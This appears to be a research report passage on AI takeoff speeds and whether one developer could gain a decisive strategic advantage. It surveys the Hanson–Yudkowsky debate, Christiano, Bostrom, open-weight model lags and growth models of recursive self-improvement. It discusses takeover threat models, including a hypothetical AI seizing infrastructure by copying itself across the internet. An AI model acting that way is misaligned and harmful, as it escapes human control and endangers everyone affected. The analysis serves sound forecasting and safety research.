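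Sytsma's equation also allows for a leader whose better technology helps it improve faster. If that effect is stronger than copying, the gap keeps growing without levelling off, even after the advantage that started it is gone. If copying is stronger, the gap fades once the leader loses that advantage.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

All these formulas assume steady growth, but growth may speed up as AI takes over more of the research. If it does, a three-month lead could mean a small gap in capability early on and a large one later. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) works through a scenario in which AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top experts in 18 months. The scenario's equations imply that the first three months cover only about 4 per cent of that range. The last three months cover the upper half, so a rival three months behind would be only halfway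 up when the leader reached the top. The paper presents these numbers as consequences of another group's assumptions rather than as estimates.

The copying formula still works under uneven growth if *m* is the average multiple over the last *L* years. The formula for a lead in time can be badly wrong, because it assumes the latest pace will continue. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a plausible course in which growth climbs from a human-speed exponential to a much faster one, stays there for a while and then levels off near some ceiling. Near the ceiling, a lead in capability can disappear as quickly as it appeared. A rival that follows the same path six months later might be behind by six years of progress at the old rate when growth is fastest, but would catch up within six months of the leader stopping.

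Whether AI progress is speeding up can also depend on the units used to measure it. Ord points out that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual rating for players, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Both descriptions are correct, since a program that gains 100 points a year multiplies those odds by about 1.8 every year. The share formula avoids this problem as long as it counts something physical, such as chips. A past lead in time mostly avoids it too, because the date on which a rival reached the leader's old level is the same on any scale that ranks the systems in the same order. A lead in capability depends most on the choice of scale, because measuring it in years of progress at the old rate requires extending the old trend.

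*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that dominance might require AI at capability level 30 while competitors are at level 15, and that arriving first might not give a decisive advantage. If rivals copy every advance after six months, the leader must climb 2.5 levels a month to keep a 15-level gap. A leader climbing one level a month would reach level 30 when its rivals were at level 24, no matter how long it had been ahead. Even a perfect scale would only average over many abilities, and that average may not be what matters.

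A system can pull ahead with only a short lead if one ability outweighs the rest. Kokotajlo's examples come from naval history, where he thinks a single ship of a new type could sometimes have defeated the whole combined fleet of the previous type. If some AI ability were like that, a lead of a few weeks could be enough, provided the leader could use the ability before its rivals had it. A leader that was years ahead on average might still lack that ability.

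## Whether one project could outgrow all the others

On 3 December 2026, the best AI model that anyone could download was about three months behind the best commercial one. If advances keep spreading that quickly, one project can outgrow all the others only by making enormous progress within a few months, or by preventing its advances from spreading. Researchers have argued since 2008 about whether either could happen. In the early years they could not measure how quickly AI advances spread, so they argued from evolution, economic history and the mathematics of feedback.

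### Improving the improver

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this question in a series of blog posts, which they later published as a book. They used "foom" to mean an AI system improving itself so fast that it leaves everyone else behind. Yudkowsky, unlike Hanson, thought this was likely.

Yudkowsky starts by distinguishing a design from the process that produces it. Natural selection produced cats, which are far more complicated than natural selection, but better cats never made natural selection work better. In the same way, people have built up science and technology with brains that have hardly changed since the first farmers. Progress has sped up in both cases because each new design makes others possible, but the process that produces the designs, which Yudkowsky calls a "protected" level, has stayed nearly the same. A few innovations did change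 that process, such as sex in biology and writing and science in human history, and progress sped up after each of them.

An AI that fully understood its own design could rewrite any part of itself, including the part that does the designing. The improved version could then do the same. Yudkowsky concluded that past economic growth was a poor guide to how fast such a system would improve, because unchanging human brains had set the pace of that growth.

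Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) compares self-improvement with reinvesting the interest on a bond. Someone who puts the interest aside gains the same amount every year, while someone who buys more bonds with it gains a larger amount each year. Yudkowsky expected an AI that reinvested its intelligence in this way either to stall, because its improvements stopped producing further improvements, or to improve too fast for people to follow. For people to keep up, its returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he called the "soft takeoff keyhole" and thought unlikely.

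One reader objected that Yudkowsky's equation doesn't make gradual growth a narrow special case. The equation sets the AI's growth rate equal to its ability multiplied by a constant. The constant can have any value, so the AI's ability could double every hour or every ten years. Yudkowsky answered a similar objection by saying that human timescales are a small part of the possible range, much as liveable temperatures are rare in the universe. That would be a good answer if the constant were random, but another reader pointed out that people build the first self-improving systems and supply their parts, so the process starts at a human pace.

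Yudkowsky didn't think that every program able to improve itself would take off, and he told Hanson in a comment on *Sustained Strong Recursion* that most AIs wouldn't. His example was the compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run. A compiler can optimise its own code, but the faster version finds the same optimisations as the old one, so the process ends almost at once.

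His main evidence that a smarter system could go much further came from human evolution. Chimpanzees share about 95 per cent of human DNA, yet only humans build nuclear reactors. A fairly small change in design seems to have made an enormous difference to ability, and natural selection didn't need exponentially more time for each step towards it. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson instead attributes human success to several modest changes in the brain that made language and culture possible. On that view, people became powerful by learning from each other, and a system working alone would miss most of that benefit.

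### Thousands of small insights

Hanson asked his readers to imagine that they were investors considering UberTool, a company that has found a set of tools that can all improve one another. It plans to keep its improvements secret, use each generation of tools to build the next, and emerge only when it can dominate most industries. Hanson thought that tools often improve one another in such bursts, but that the bursts usually run out quickly. He counted at most three in human history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

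The nearest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build better tools for building computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had the right idea years before nearly everyone else, and a skilled team that used its own inventions. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have saved the team. Good tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them. A project that works in secret must find them all itself, so it has to innovate as fast as the rest of the world put together.

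Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He cared about how quickly a project's output improved its ability to produce more, and a mouse saves an engineer some time without making the engineer much more inventive. Hanson had tested Yudkowsky's theory against history in June 2008, some months before this exchange. If changes to the protected level matter most, the arrival of human culture should have raised growth rates far more than farming or industry did. Hanson thought all three had raised them by similar amounts. He also doubted that writing had caused farming, since few early farmers could write. The test is weak, however, because it has only three cases, none of which involved a system that could redesign itself.

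The two men agreed more about what would let one competitor pull far ahead. Hanson listed unequal resources, advantages that build on earlier wins, and designs that depend on a few crucial choices. Competitors stay closer together when they buy from each other, use the same standards and learn each other's secrets. He thought information had leaked much more easily in the farming and industrial revolutions than in the early history of life, when one form of life eliminated all the others. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added the speed of the feedback loop.

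Hanson still held his view in 2019, though he had never put the chance of foom at zero. He told AI Impacts that innovation is rarely "lumpy", meaning that few advances make a large difference on their own. The most-cited papers in any academic field receive only a small share of its citations, and the best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800 onwards. He accepted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, was a lump, but no larger than others in the previous 70 years of computing. Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson from AlphaGo, because it used few new techniques and still broke the trend in Go. Both descriptions can be true, because citations show how evenly researchers share credit for ideas, while a small idea can sometimes make a large difference to what a system can do.

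### Slow self-improvement before fast

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, argued for gradual progress in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He expected AI to become extremely powerful and to improve itself, but thought the world would already have changed a great deal by then. An AI that is mediocre at improving itself should come before one that is great at it, and companies would build and use the mediocre one because it would still be valuable. By the time the great one arrived, its developer's rivals would have AI nearly as good, and background progress would be much faster than today's.

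Competition should lead someone to build a weaker but still very profitable AI before anyone builds one able to take over the world. Christiano argued that if a certain sum would pay for an AI able to take over the world, then six months earlier half that sum would probably have bought one able to transform it. Someone would have spent the money, if only for six months of enormous profits.

Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is whether world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At the present growth rate of about 3 per cent a year, doubling takes about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, so even a slow takeoff would be faster than any growth in history. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

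In an online exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky answers the essay passage by passage. He grants that a slightly worse AI will come before a great one but denies that it must have nearly as much effect. He argues that chimpanzees have most of the machinery of a human brain but far less than a tenth of the impact, and that no cryptocurrency with 95 per cent of Bitcoin's ideas carried a tenth of its transactions a year earlier. He also thinks a mediocre self-improver might come only a month, or even an hour, before a great one.

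His clearest example is a nuclear chain reaction, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. After 10,000 generations, a million neutrons become about 45 if each generation is 0.999 times the size of the last, and about 22 billion if it is 1.001 times the size. A small improvement in an AI's ability to improve itself might make a similar difference.

The example leaves out how long a generation lasts. At a factor of 1.001, the number of neutrons doubles every 693 generations. That takes less than a tenth of a second if each generation lasts a ten-thousandth of a second, but nearly 58 years if each lasts a month. An AI could therefore cross Yudkowsky's threshold and still improve slowly enough for rivals to copy it.

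He also objected to measuring takeoff by economic output, because many obstacles to growth are legal and bureaucratic. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if approval takes months. He expected world output to stay on trend until an AI was powerful enough to get around such obstacles, by which time it would be too late to react.

Christiano's test can also mislead when progress is smooth. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers a world in which AI can replace people perfectly and total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI produces as much as people do. AI output was almost nothing four years earlier, so with a little human growth the total has already doubled over those four years, and the test narrowly counts the takeoff as slow. If AI output grows tenfold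 a year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces only an eighth as much as people do. Apart from any human growth, total output rose just 12.5 per cent over the previous four years, so the test counts the takeoff as fast. AI output never jumps in either case, and rivals on the same curve could keep up.

### Many sectors advancing together

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik argues for a soft takeoff, expecting AI to spread through society in small steps while many sectors adapt at once. He had leaned towards Yudkowsky's view until a friend pointed out in 2014 how much computing power a human-level mind would need. He came to think that even a perfect algorithm would depend on hardware, which improves steadily, and on data, which often matters more than the choice of algorithm.

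He found especially convincing the engineer J. Storrs Hall's argument that an AI trying to become a world power entirely through its own efforts would have to outpace an economy of seven billion people, with all their factories and natural resources. Hall thought it would do better to specialise, sell its services and buy whatever else it needed. The researcher Anders Sandberg similarly argued that as a field of knowledge grows, a project needs more kinds of specialist, and if it hires them all it is no longer small.

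These arguments work well against a small, isolated project, but less well against a large company that already trades with everyone else. Such a company can buy chips and electricity from the world economy, so to pull ahead in AI it only has to outpace the few other companies doing the same research, not the whole economy.

Tomasik allowed for exceptions. A government might take over AI development and keep it secret, as the United States did with the atomic bomb, although he expected the project would still progress in small steps. He also thought an AI with only human-level intelligence might gain control of infrastructure by copying itself across the internet. He found this more plausible than rapid self-improvement, and the AI wouldn't have to be far more capable than its rivals to do it.

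K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, went further in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He described advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each doing a particular kind of task. Some do AI research tasks, such as preparing training data, proposing designs and testing the results. As AI takes over more of these tasks, it improves faster without any single system having to improve itself. If someone then built a lone self-improving agent, the world would already have excellent automated research and security, and the agent's ability to improve AI would not be unusual.

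Drexler's argument, unlike Hanson's, still works if the feedback loop is very fast. But a company that owns the best research services could keep them for itself and sell weaker ones, and its whole collection might then outgrow everyone else's. AI research in 2026 partly resembles Drexler's picture, because many agents write code and run experiments under human direction, but most of these agents run on general models from a handful of companies.

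### How long a takeoff lasts and how far behind the rivals are

Bostrom compares the length of the takeoff with the lag between the leading project and the next, which avoids having to decide whether progress is lumpy. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, the second project probably won't have started its own before the first has finished. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably take off together. A takeoff of months or years could produce either outcome. He found that the leader in earlier races for strategically important technologies was typically a few months to a few years ahead. The Soviet Union, for example, tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States.

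Suppose a rival follows the leader's path exactly, three months behind. If the takeoff lasts a year, the rival is nine months into its own when the leader finishes, but if the takeoff lasts a month, the rival is still two months from starting.

Even then, a lead is only decisive if whoever holds it can and will use it. Tomasik notes that the United States had a nuclear monopoly for several years and didn't destroy the Soviet Union. He adds that advanced AI might make a monopoly easier to keep by allowing much better surveillance. He also suggests that a country with superintelligence might simply outcompete the others economically.

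Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a long takeoff doesn't rule out a decisive strategic advantage, because short leads are worth more when everything moves faster. His later correction about shared ideas narrowed the claim, but it could still hold for a project that makes most of its own advances and keeps them secret. AI Impacts judges in *Will AI see sudden progress?* that someone could take over the world without a sudden jump in technology, but that this is less likely than with one.

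For all of these arguments, then, much depends on how quickly rivals can reproduce an advance.

### How far behind the followers are

Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and run it. The leaders mostly don't. The time open-weight models take to catch up with them is therefore a public, though imperfect, measure of the copying delay.

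*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares an open-weight model's score with the first day on which a public commercial model did as well. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight models with 337 points on an index that combines many tests. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The commercial leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

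The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, and then it drops. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. For earlier models, Raschka puts the lag on release at 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a similar method and finds that the lag peaked at almost 10 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, then fell to between two and three and a half months. DeepSeek-R1 appeared only a month after V3, so a single release can cut the lag by more than half.

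The delay also depends on the kind of test. Epoch AI measures general capability, while Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, looks only at cybersecurity. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from an organisation that promotes open software, uses METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison made after January 2025, separates public tests from private ones.

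| Source | Comparison | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best model on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Best American model on the same day | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public tests | 4–6 months |
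| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private tests | 8–10 months |

Results on private tests suggest that the lower figures understate how far behind the followers are. Developers can tune their models to public tests or accidentally train on the questions, which is harder to do when the questions are kept private. Epoch's average gap is 8 points, or more than seven months of progress at the field's long-run rate of 13 points a year. The followers may therefore be further behind in ability than a four-month lag implies.

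It is also unclear whether the followers are gaining. Epoch's earlier estimate of the average lag was three months, slightly less than its figure for 2026. But Mozilla finds that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That seems doubtful, because the latest estimate for leading models is a doubling every 3.6 months. Copying also becomes less useful as a follower approaches the leader, since there is less left to copy. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, says they are in perpetual catch-up because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

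The leading companies are closer to each other than to the open-weight developers. In autumn 2026, OpenAI was two or three months ahead of Anthropic on some tests and two or three months behind on others.

At the current pace, a lag of about three months gives the leader a modest advantage. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, 93 days is about 0.85 doublings, so the leader can complete tasks 1.8 times as long as the followers can. If the leader improved ten times as fast and the followers still took 93 days to catch up, the gap would be 8.5 doublings, and the leader's tasks would be about 360 times as long.

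### What spreads an advance, and what could stop it

The largest advances have spread through published research. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and competitors built on it. Companies have since become more secretive. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size or training method.

Secrecy has delayed competitors less than one might expect. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely known reasoning model, without explaining how to train one. DeepSeek released R1 the following January, the 130-day lag in Raschka's list, and described its own method. Other researchers could see from o1's public performance that the approach worked, so they knew where to direct their own research.

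Followers can also learn directly from a leader's model through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to pass much of R1's reasoning ability on to smaller models. OpenAI said at the time that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling OpenAI's models. Distillation can save a follower much of the leader's work, but the follower still needs access to the stronger model and can't overtake it just by imitating its answers.

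People also carry knowledge between projects. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Meta hired a group of OpenAI researchers for its new laboratory in 2025. Researchers who change jobs know which experiments failed, and published papers rarely mention those failures. Less knowledge could spread this way if AI systems do more of the research, because fewer people would need to know how the best methods work.

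Some advantages don't spread this way. A rival that learns a method still needs chips to use it, although Chinese developers have stayed within a few months of the leaders despite American restrictions on chip exports. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies continuous training on user feedback as the first clear technical area in which closed companies could dominate. This feedback comes from millions of interactions with a company's own product, which its rivals can't access.

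A leader could best prevent copying by keeping its model for internal use. Rivals couldn't distil it, use it for their own research or even learn from its results that a new approach worked. Raschka cautions that companies may have reached a given score with private models before any public model did. Suppose a leader uses a new model internally for four months before releasing it, while a follower releases a matching model after one month of internal use. If the follower's release came three months after the leader's, the real lag would be six months.

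A company that keeps its best model private also loses revenue that could pay for chips, and a rival might sell something nearly as good. Christiano's argument about profits applies here, since a company with many competitors has a strong reason to release early. That reason would weaken if the model were worth more as a researcher than as a product. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* predicts that if AI research became fully automated by the end of 2027, the resulting intelligence explosion would depend mostly on software, which would make a decisive strategic advantage more likely. A company can improve software quickly on chips it already has, whereas building more chips takes suppliers, factories and time.

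### What events have settled

Hanson was wrong about timing. In 2019 he thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several, but seven years later AI systems can finish software tasks that take a person a week. He also expected intelligence to require many specialised tools, but the same general models now lead in mathematics, programming and many other subjects, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected.

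Yudkowsky's picture of an AI rewriting its own source code has held up less well. One reader of *Hard Takeoff* objected in 2008 that an AI's mind would consist mostly of learned connections, with only a small amount of code to optimise. The reader thought such a system might be unable to rewrite itself but could still build a better successor. This fairly describes how AI helps to improve AI in 2026. Training a successor takes a great many chips, so even the leading companies depend on other firms' factories, as Hanson and Hall would have expected.

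Christiano was right that partial self-improvement would come first. AI was already doing a substantial part of Anthropic's research while people still directed it, and the pace of the company's progress had roughly doubled without anything like a foom. So AI did not go straight from useless to brilliant at AI research. A later threshold of the kind Yudkowsky described is still possible, because a chain reaction just below its threshold also looks manageable.

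The economic test remains open because world output has not yet doubled within four years, let alone within one. Yudkowsky expected output to stay near its trend until very late, and Christiano's four-year doubling could still come, so ordinary growth in 2026 is little evidence for either view over the other.

The evidence so far favors Hanson's view of how advances spread. No company has kept a large lead for long, and secrecy has usually delayed followers by months. But all of this evidence comes from a period when people still directed the research and companies sold models close to their best, so it can't show how long the delay would be if one company automated its research completely and kept the results to itself. A takeoff that compressed years of progress into a few months would last about as long as the present lag, and Bostrom thought the outcome could go either way in that case.

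## What sets the speed of the feedback loop

The speed of recursive self-improvement depends on how much each round of improvement adds and how long a round takes. Most mathematical models focus on the size of the gains and treat improvement as continuous. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), Ord argued that the length of the rounds matters more for the most extreme kinds of growth. Round length also limits how quickly a system can pull ahead of its rivals, because a developer whose rounds take three months completes only four a year.

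### The growth equation

The usual model has a single equation. If *A* is the capability of an AI system that works on its own improvement, then

rate of improvement = *k* × *A*^*r*,

where *k* sets the pace at the start and *r* sets how strongly capability feeds back into the pace. If *r* is 0, there is no feedback, and the system gains the same amount every year. If *r* is 1, doubling the capability doubles the pace, so capability grows by a fixed percentage a year, which is exponential growth. Between 0 and 1, the yearly gains get larger but growth is slower than exponential. If *r* is above 1, doubling the capability more than doubles the pace, and each doubling arrives sooner than the last.

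Each doubling takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the one before. The table shows the result for a system whose first doubling takes a year.

| *r* | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times as long | 1,023 years |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as long | 75 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 0.7 times as long | 3.3 years |
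| 2 | Half as long | Just under 2 years |

In the last two rows, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into 3.4 years for an *r* of 1.5 and two years for an *r* of 2. Mathematicians call the date at which the curve reaches infinity a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects real capability to become infinite. Something the equation leaves out would limit growth first, but by then the equation might have been accurate over an enormous range of capability. His example is human population. The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over the last million years the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size, which corresponds to an *r* of 2. Population growth has slowed since the 1960s.

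Some measures of AI could reach infinity without anything dramatic happening. A system that never failed at the kinds of tasks METR tests would have an infinite time horizon, but it might still be bad at other kinds of work.

### Where the exponent comes from

The equation follows from a theory of economic growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In Jones's theory, technology *A* improves at the rate

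δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β),

where *L* is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The other two parameters describe different reasons why research disappoints:

- λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work and poor coordination. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.6 times as fast.
- β, which is above 0, allows for ideas becoming harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of *A* cuts the percentage growth that the same researchers can achieve by about 30 per cent.

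With a fixed number of researchers, growth is slower than exponential. Jones thought technology had kept growing exponentially because the number of researchers had grown exponentially along with the population.

If AI does the research, the number of researchers depends on *A* itself. Let *A* be the efficiency of the AI software and *C* the available computing power. The amount of AI labour is then *C* × *A*, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Putting this in place of *L* gives

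δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(1 + λ − β).

If computing power stays constant, this is the growth equation with *r* = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates without limit if λ is larger than β, meaning that the extra researchers more than make up for the harder problems. With the values above, *r* is 1.2 and each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the last. If β were 0.9 instead of 0.5, *r* would be 0.8 and each doubling would take 15 per cent longer. Nobody can measure either parameter precisely enough to be sure whether λ is larger than β for AI research.

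Here *A* is the number of equally able researchers that can run on the same chips, so the model describes an explosion in the amount of research labour rather than in intelligence. Ord treats the model as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter.

He also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without leading to a singularity. Suppose that each AI researcher's productivity rises in proportion to the logarithm of the number of AI researchers. *A* then grows at a rate proportional to *A* × log *A*, so it eventually overtakes every exponential curve but remains finite on every date. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, though closely associated with the idea of a technological singularity, thought this form more plausible than one that reaches infinity.

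### Solomonoff's four years

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, worked out an especially simple case in 1985. Computer speeds had been doubling about every two years. Suppose that AI systems take over the research behind that trend and run on the computers they improve. When the computers become twice as fast, so do the researchers, and the next doubling takes one year instead of two. The one after that takes six months, then three months, and so on. In years, the total is

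2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4.

Computer speed would become infinite after four years, although it only ever doubles. This is the growth equation with an *r* of 2.

The calculation leaves out the time needed to manufacture and install chips. The tenth doubling would take about a day and a half, and the twentieth about two minutes. In those two minutes, the AI systems would have to design a new generation of chips, manufacture them and install them. Faster computers let the AI systems think faster, but don't make a factory run a million times as fast.

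The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that the total time can be finite even if speed doesn't double with each generation of machines. It is still finite if speed grows with the square of the generation number, so that the tenth generation is 100 times as fast as the first and the twentieth is 400 times as fast. If the first generation takes two years, the total is about 3.3 years. If speed grows only in proportion to the generation number, so that the tenth generation is 10 times as fast and the twentieth is 20 times as fast, the total time has no limit, and no quantity, including speed, reaches infinity on any date.

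### Improvement in rounds

In the growth equation, every small gain immediately helps to produce the next. In practice, an AI system has to finish designing, training or building something before anyone can benefit from it. Ord compares this with the howl of a microphone that picks up its own speaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound grows in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time it takes to travel between them. Steps that short hardly matter, but a step in AI development can last months.

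Suppose a system's capability, *A*, starts at 1 and grows at a rate of *A*² per month. If improvement is continuous, *A* becomes infinite after exactly one month. If the gains instead arrive once a month, *A* goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is far faster than exponential growth, but *A* stays finite because only a finite number of rounds can take place before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. The same is true whenever the generation time has a minimum, however short.

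Ord's theorem gives two conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for a singularity when improvement comes in rounds. The rounds must shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them take a finite total time, and their gains must add up without limit.

Solomonoff's example meets both conditions, since the rounds add up to four years and each one doubles the computers' speed. If no round can take less than a month, the first five still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, but each later round takes a month. Four years after the start, when the speed in the original example becomes infinite, the computers are 64 times as fast as they were at the start. Their speed then doubles every month, or grows about 4,000-fold a year. There is no singularity, but that would probably matter little to anyone competing with such a project.

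The gains can be small. Adding 1 unit, then a half, then a third and so on is enough, because the sum eventually passes any number. But the generation times have to shrink faster than that. If rounds last a year, then half a year, then a third of a year and so on, the first thousand take about seven and a half years, and the total time grows without limit as more rounds are added.

These results make a singularity less likely than the continuous models imply, and they change how to interpret accelerating progress. If a measure of capability grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after, and the pattern lasts a year, capability will be about 310 times its starting level. This growth is faster than exponential, yet it never leads to a singularity. Ord adds that measurements over a limited period can't settle whether a singularity is coming, because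 that depends on what happens over the whole remaining range.

A system can pull ahead without a singularity if it sustains a high enough speed multiple, but the longer each round takes, the more progress that round must produce. To sustain a speed multiple of ten, a developer must make two and a half years' worth of background progress per round if rounds take three months, or ten days' worth if they take a day.

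### How long each loop takes

AI can help improve AI in several ways, each with its own generation time. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops. The classic one runs through software alone. A finer division is more useful for studying speed. The table combines figures from Ord with rough estimates.

| What AI improves | Likely time for one round |
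|---|---|
| The machines and methods that make chips | Years to decades |
| Chip designs for existing factories | Years |
| A new model trained from scratch | Months |
| An existing model, through further training | Days to months |
| The software around a model, such as its tools and instructions | Hours to days |

Ord gives a generation time of seconds for the software around a model. An AI agent can rewrite its own instructions that quickly, but finding out whether the new version is better usually means trying it on many tasks.

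*Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson, puts the training run for a new model at about three months and the time between releases of leading models at one to two years. Research before the run takes up much of that time. Releases have since become more frequent, although a new release doesn't always require training from scratch.

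Only further training and changes to the surrounding software could noticeably improve a system within days, but the gains might be large. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Davidson, a single such improvement often helps in a particular area as much as using more than five times the training compute would, and occasionally as much as using about a hundred times. By Ho and colleagues' formula, five times the compute is equivalent to roughly half a year of progress. Two such improvements in the same area within a week could therefore put a system about a year ahead in that area.

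To sustain rapid progress, an AI system would have to keep finding improvements. Ord expects these short loops to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same, because they cover only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. An agent that keeps redesigning its own tools will soon have tools about as good as it can use. A sudden jump within days is therefore plausible, but sustained growth at that pace would require a way to change the model itself in days. Eth and Davidson think researchers might find a way to do this, such as modifying parts of a finished model instead of training a new one.

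The speed of the whole process probably depends mostly on training runs. Ord suggests requiring leading developers to report their generation times for both initial training and later reinforcement learning. These figures would give outsiders some idea of the fastest pace a developer could sustain.

### A software-only explosion

Eth and Davidson examine a case in which AI has fully automated AI research and the number of chips stays fixed. In their example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of AI software, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers.

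Progress accelerates if each doubling of the workforce requires less than twice as much research as the one before. If the second doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to write them. If the third takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half. If the number of papers required keeps growing by half each time, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, and the workforce in the model becomes infinite eight months after the start.

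Eth and Davidson summarise this with a number they call *r*. This report calls it *R*, because *r* is already the exponent in the growth equation. *R* is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far. If researchers lose nothing by working in parallel, the exponent *r* equals 2 − 1/*R*, so both numbers pass 1 at the same point.

*R* is easier to estimate than the exponent because people have been doing software research for decades. Researchers at Epoch found a central estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Their central estimates in other fields were 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.6 for data efficiency in reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson raised the estimate for AI to between 1 and 4, since these studies miss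 improvements that make AI more capable rather than more efficient. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers' computing power grew every year and that of AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would not.

Growth differs greatly across that range of *R*. Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes a month, which is at the fast end of Eth and Davidson's rough guess for the pace after full automation. If *R* is 0.5, software becomes 13 times as efficient in the first year. If *R* is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35 per cent longer than the last, and software becomes roughly 30 times as efficient in a little under a year. If *R* is 2, efficiency in the model reaches infinity after about three and a half months.

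Even a loop that slows down could stand out for a while. The field's effective compute has been growing about 27-fold a year, or doubling roughly every 77 days. With an *R* of 0.7, the developer's successive doublings take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. The developer would grow faster than the field's earlier trend for about six months and then more slowly, unless it also got more chips. In practice it would get more, so Eth and Davidson think an explosion is more likely than their fixed-hardware calculation suggests.

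The argument is weakest where it extends a relationship found among human researchers to a very different workforce. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports that experts "disagree wildly" about whether the loop would accelerate. Some expect several years of progress in a single year, while others expect harder problems or a shortage of computing power to prevent the acceleration.

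### The effect of training time

Davidson looked separately at whether training would hold such an explosion back. He estimated that software must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles, which corresponds to an exponent of 1.2. The true number of doublings could be as low as two or higher than ten. If developers have to train each new model from scratch, five doublings become six, because they use the extra one to train an equally good model in half the time.

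On this calculation, training slows the acceleration by only about 20 per cent. But the calculation assumes that training runs have been getting shorter as AI gradually took over the research. Davidson also modelled a sudden start, in which AI takes over when software is already doubling every month but training still takes as long as before. The table shows how long software then takes to reach infinity in the model.

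| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run of 30 days | First training run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

With a training run of 100 days, the explosion lasts more than three times as long. Davidson concluded that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless developers shorten their training runs beforehand or find large gains that don't require retraining.

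These times depend on training runs becoming shorter without limit. Ord thinks the runs would reach some minimum length, after which growth would be a very fast exponential instead of a singularity. But the early doublings take up most of the time in each case, so a minimum of a few days would change the ending much more than the first few months.

### What the forecasts say

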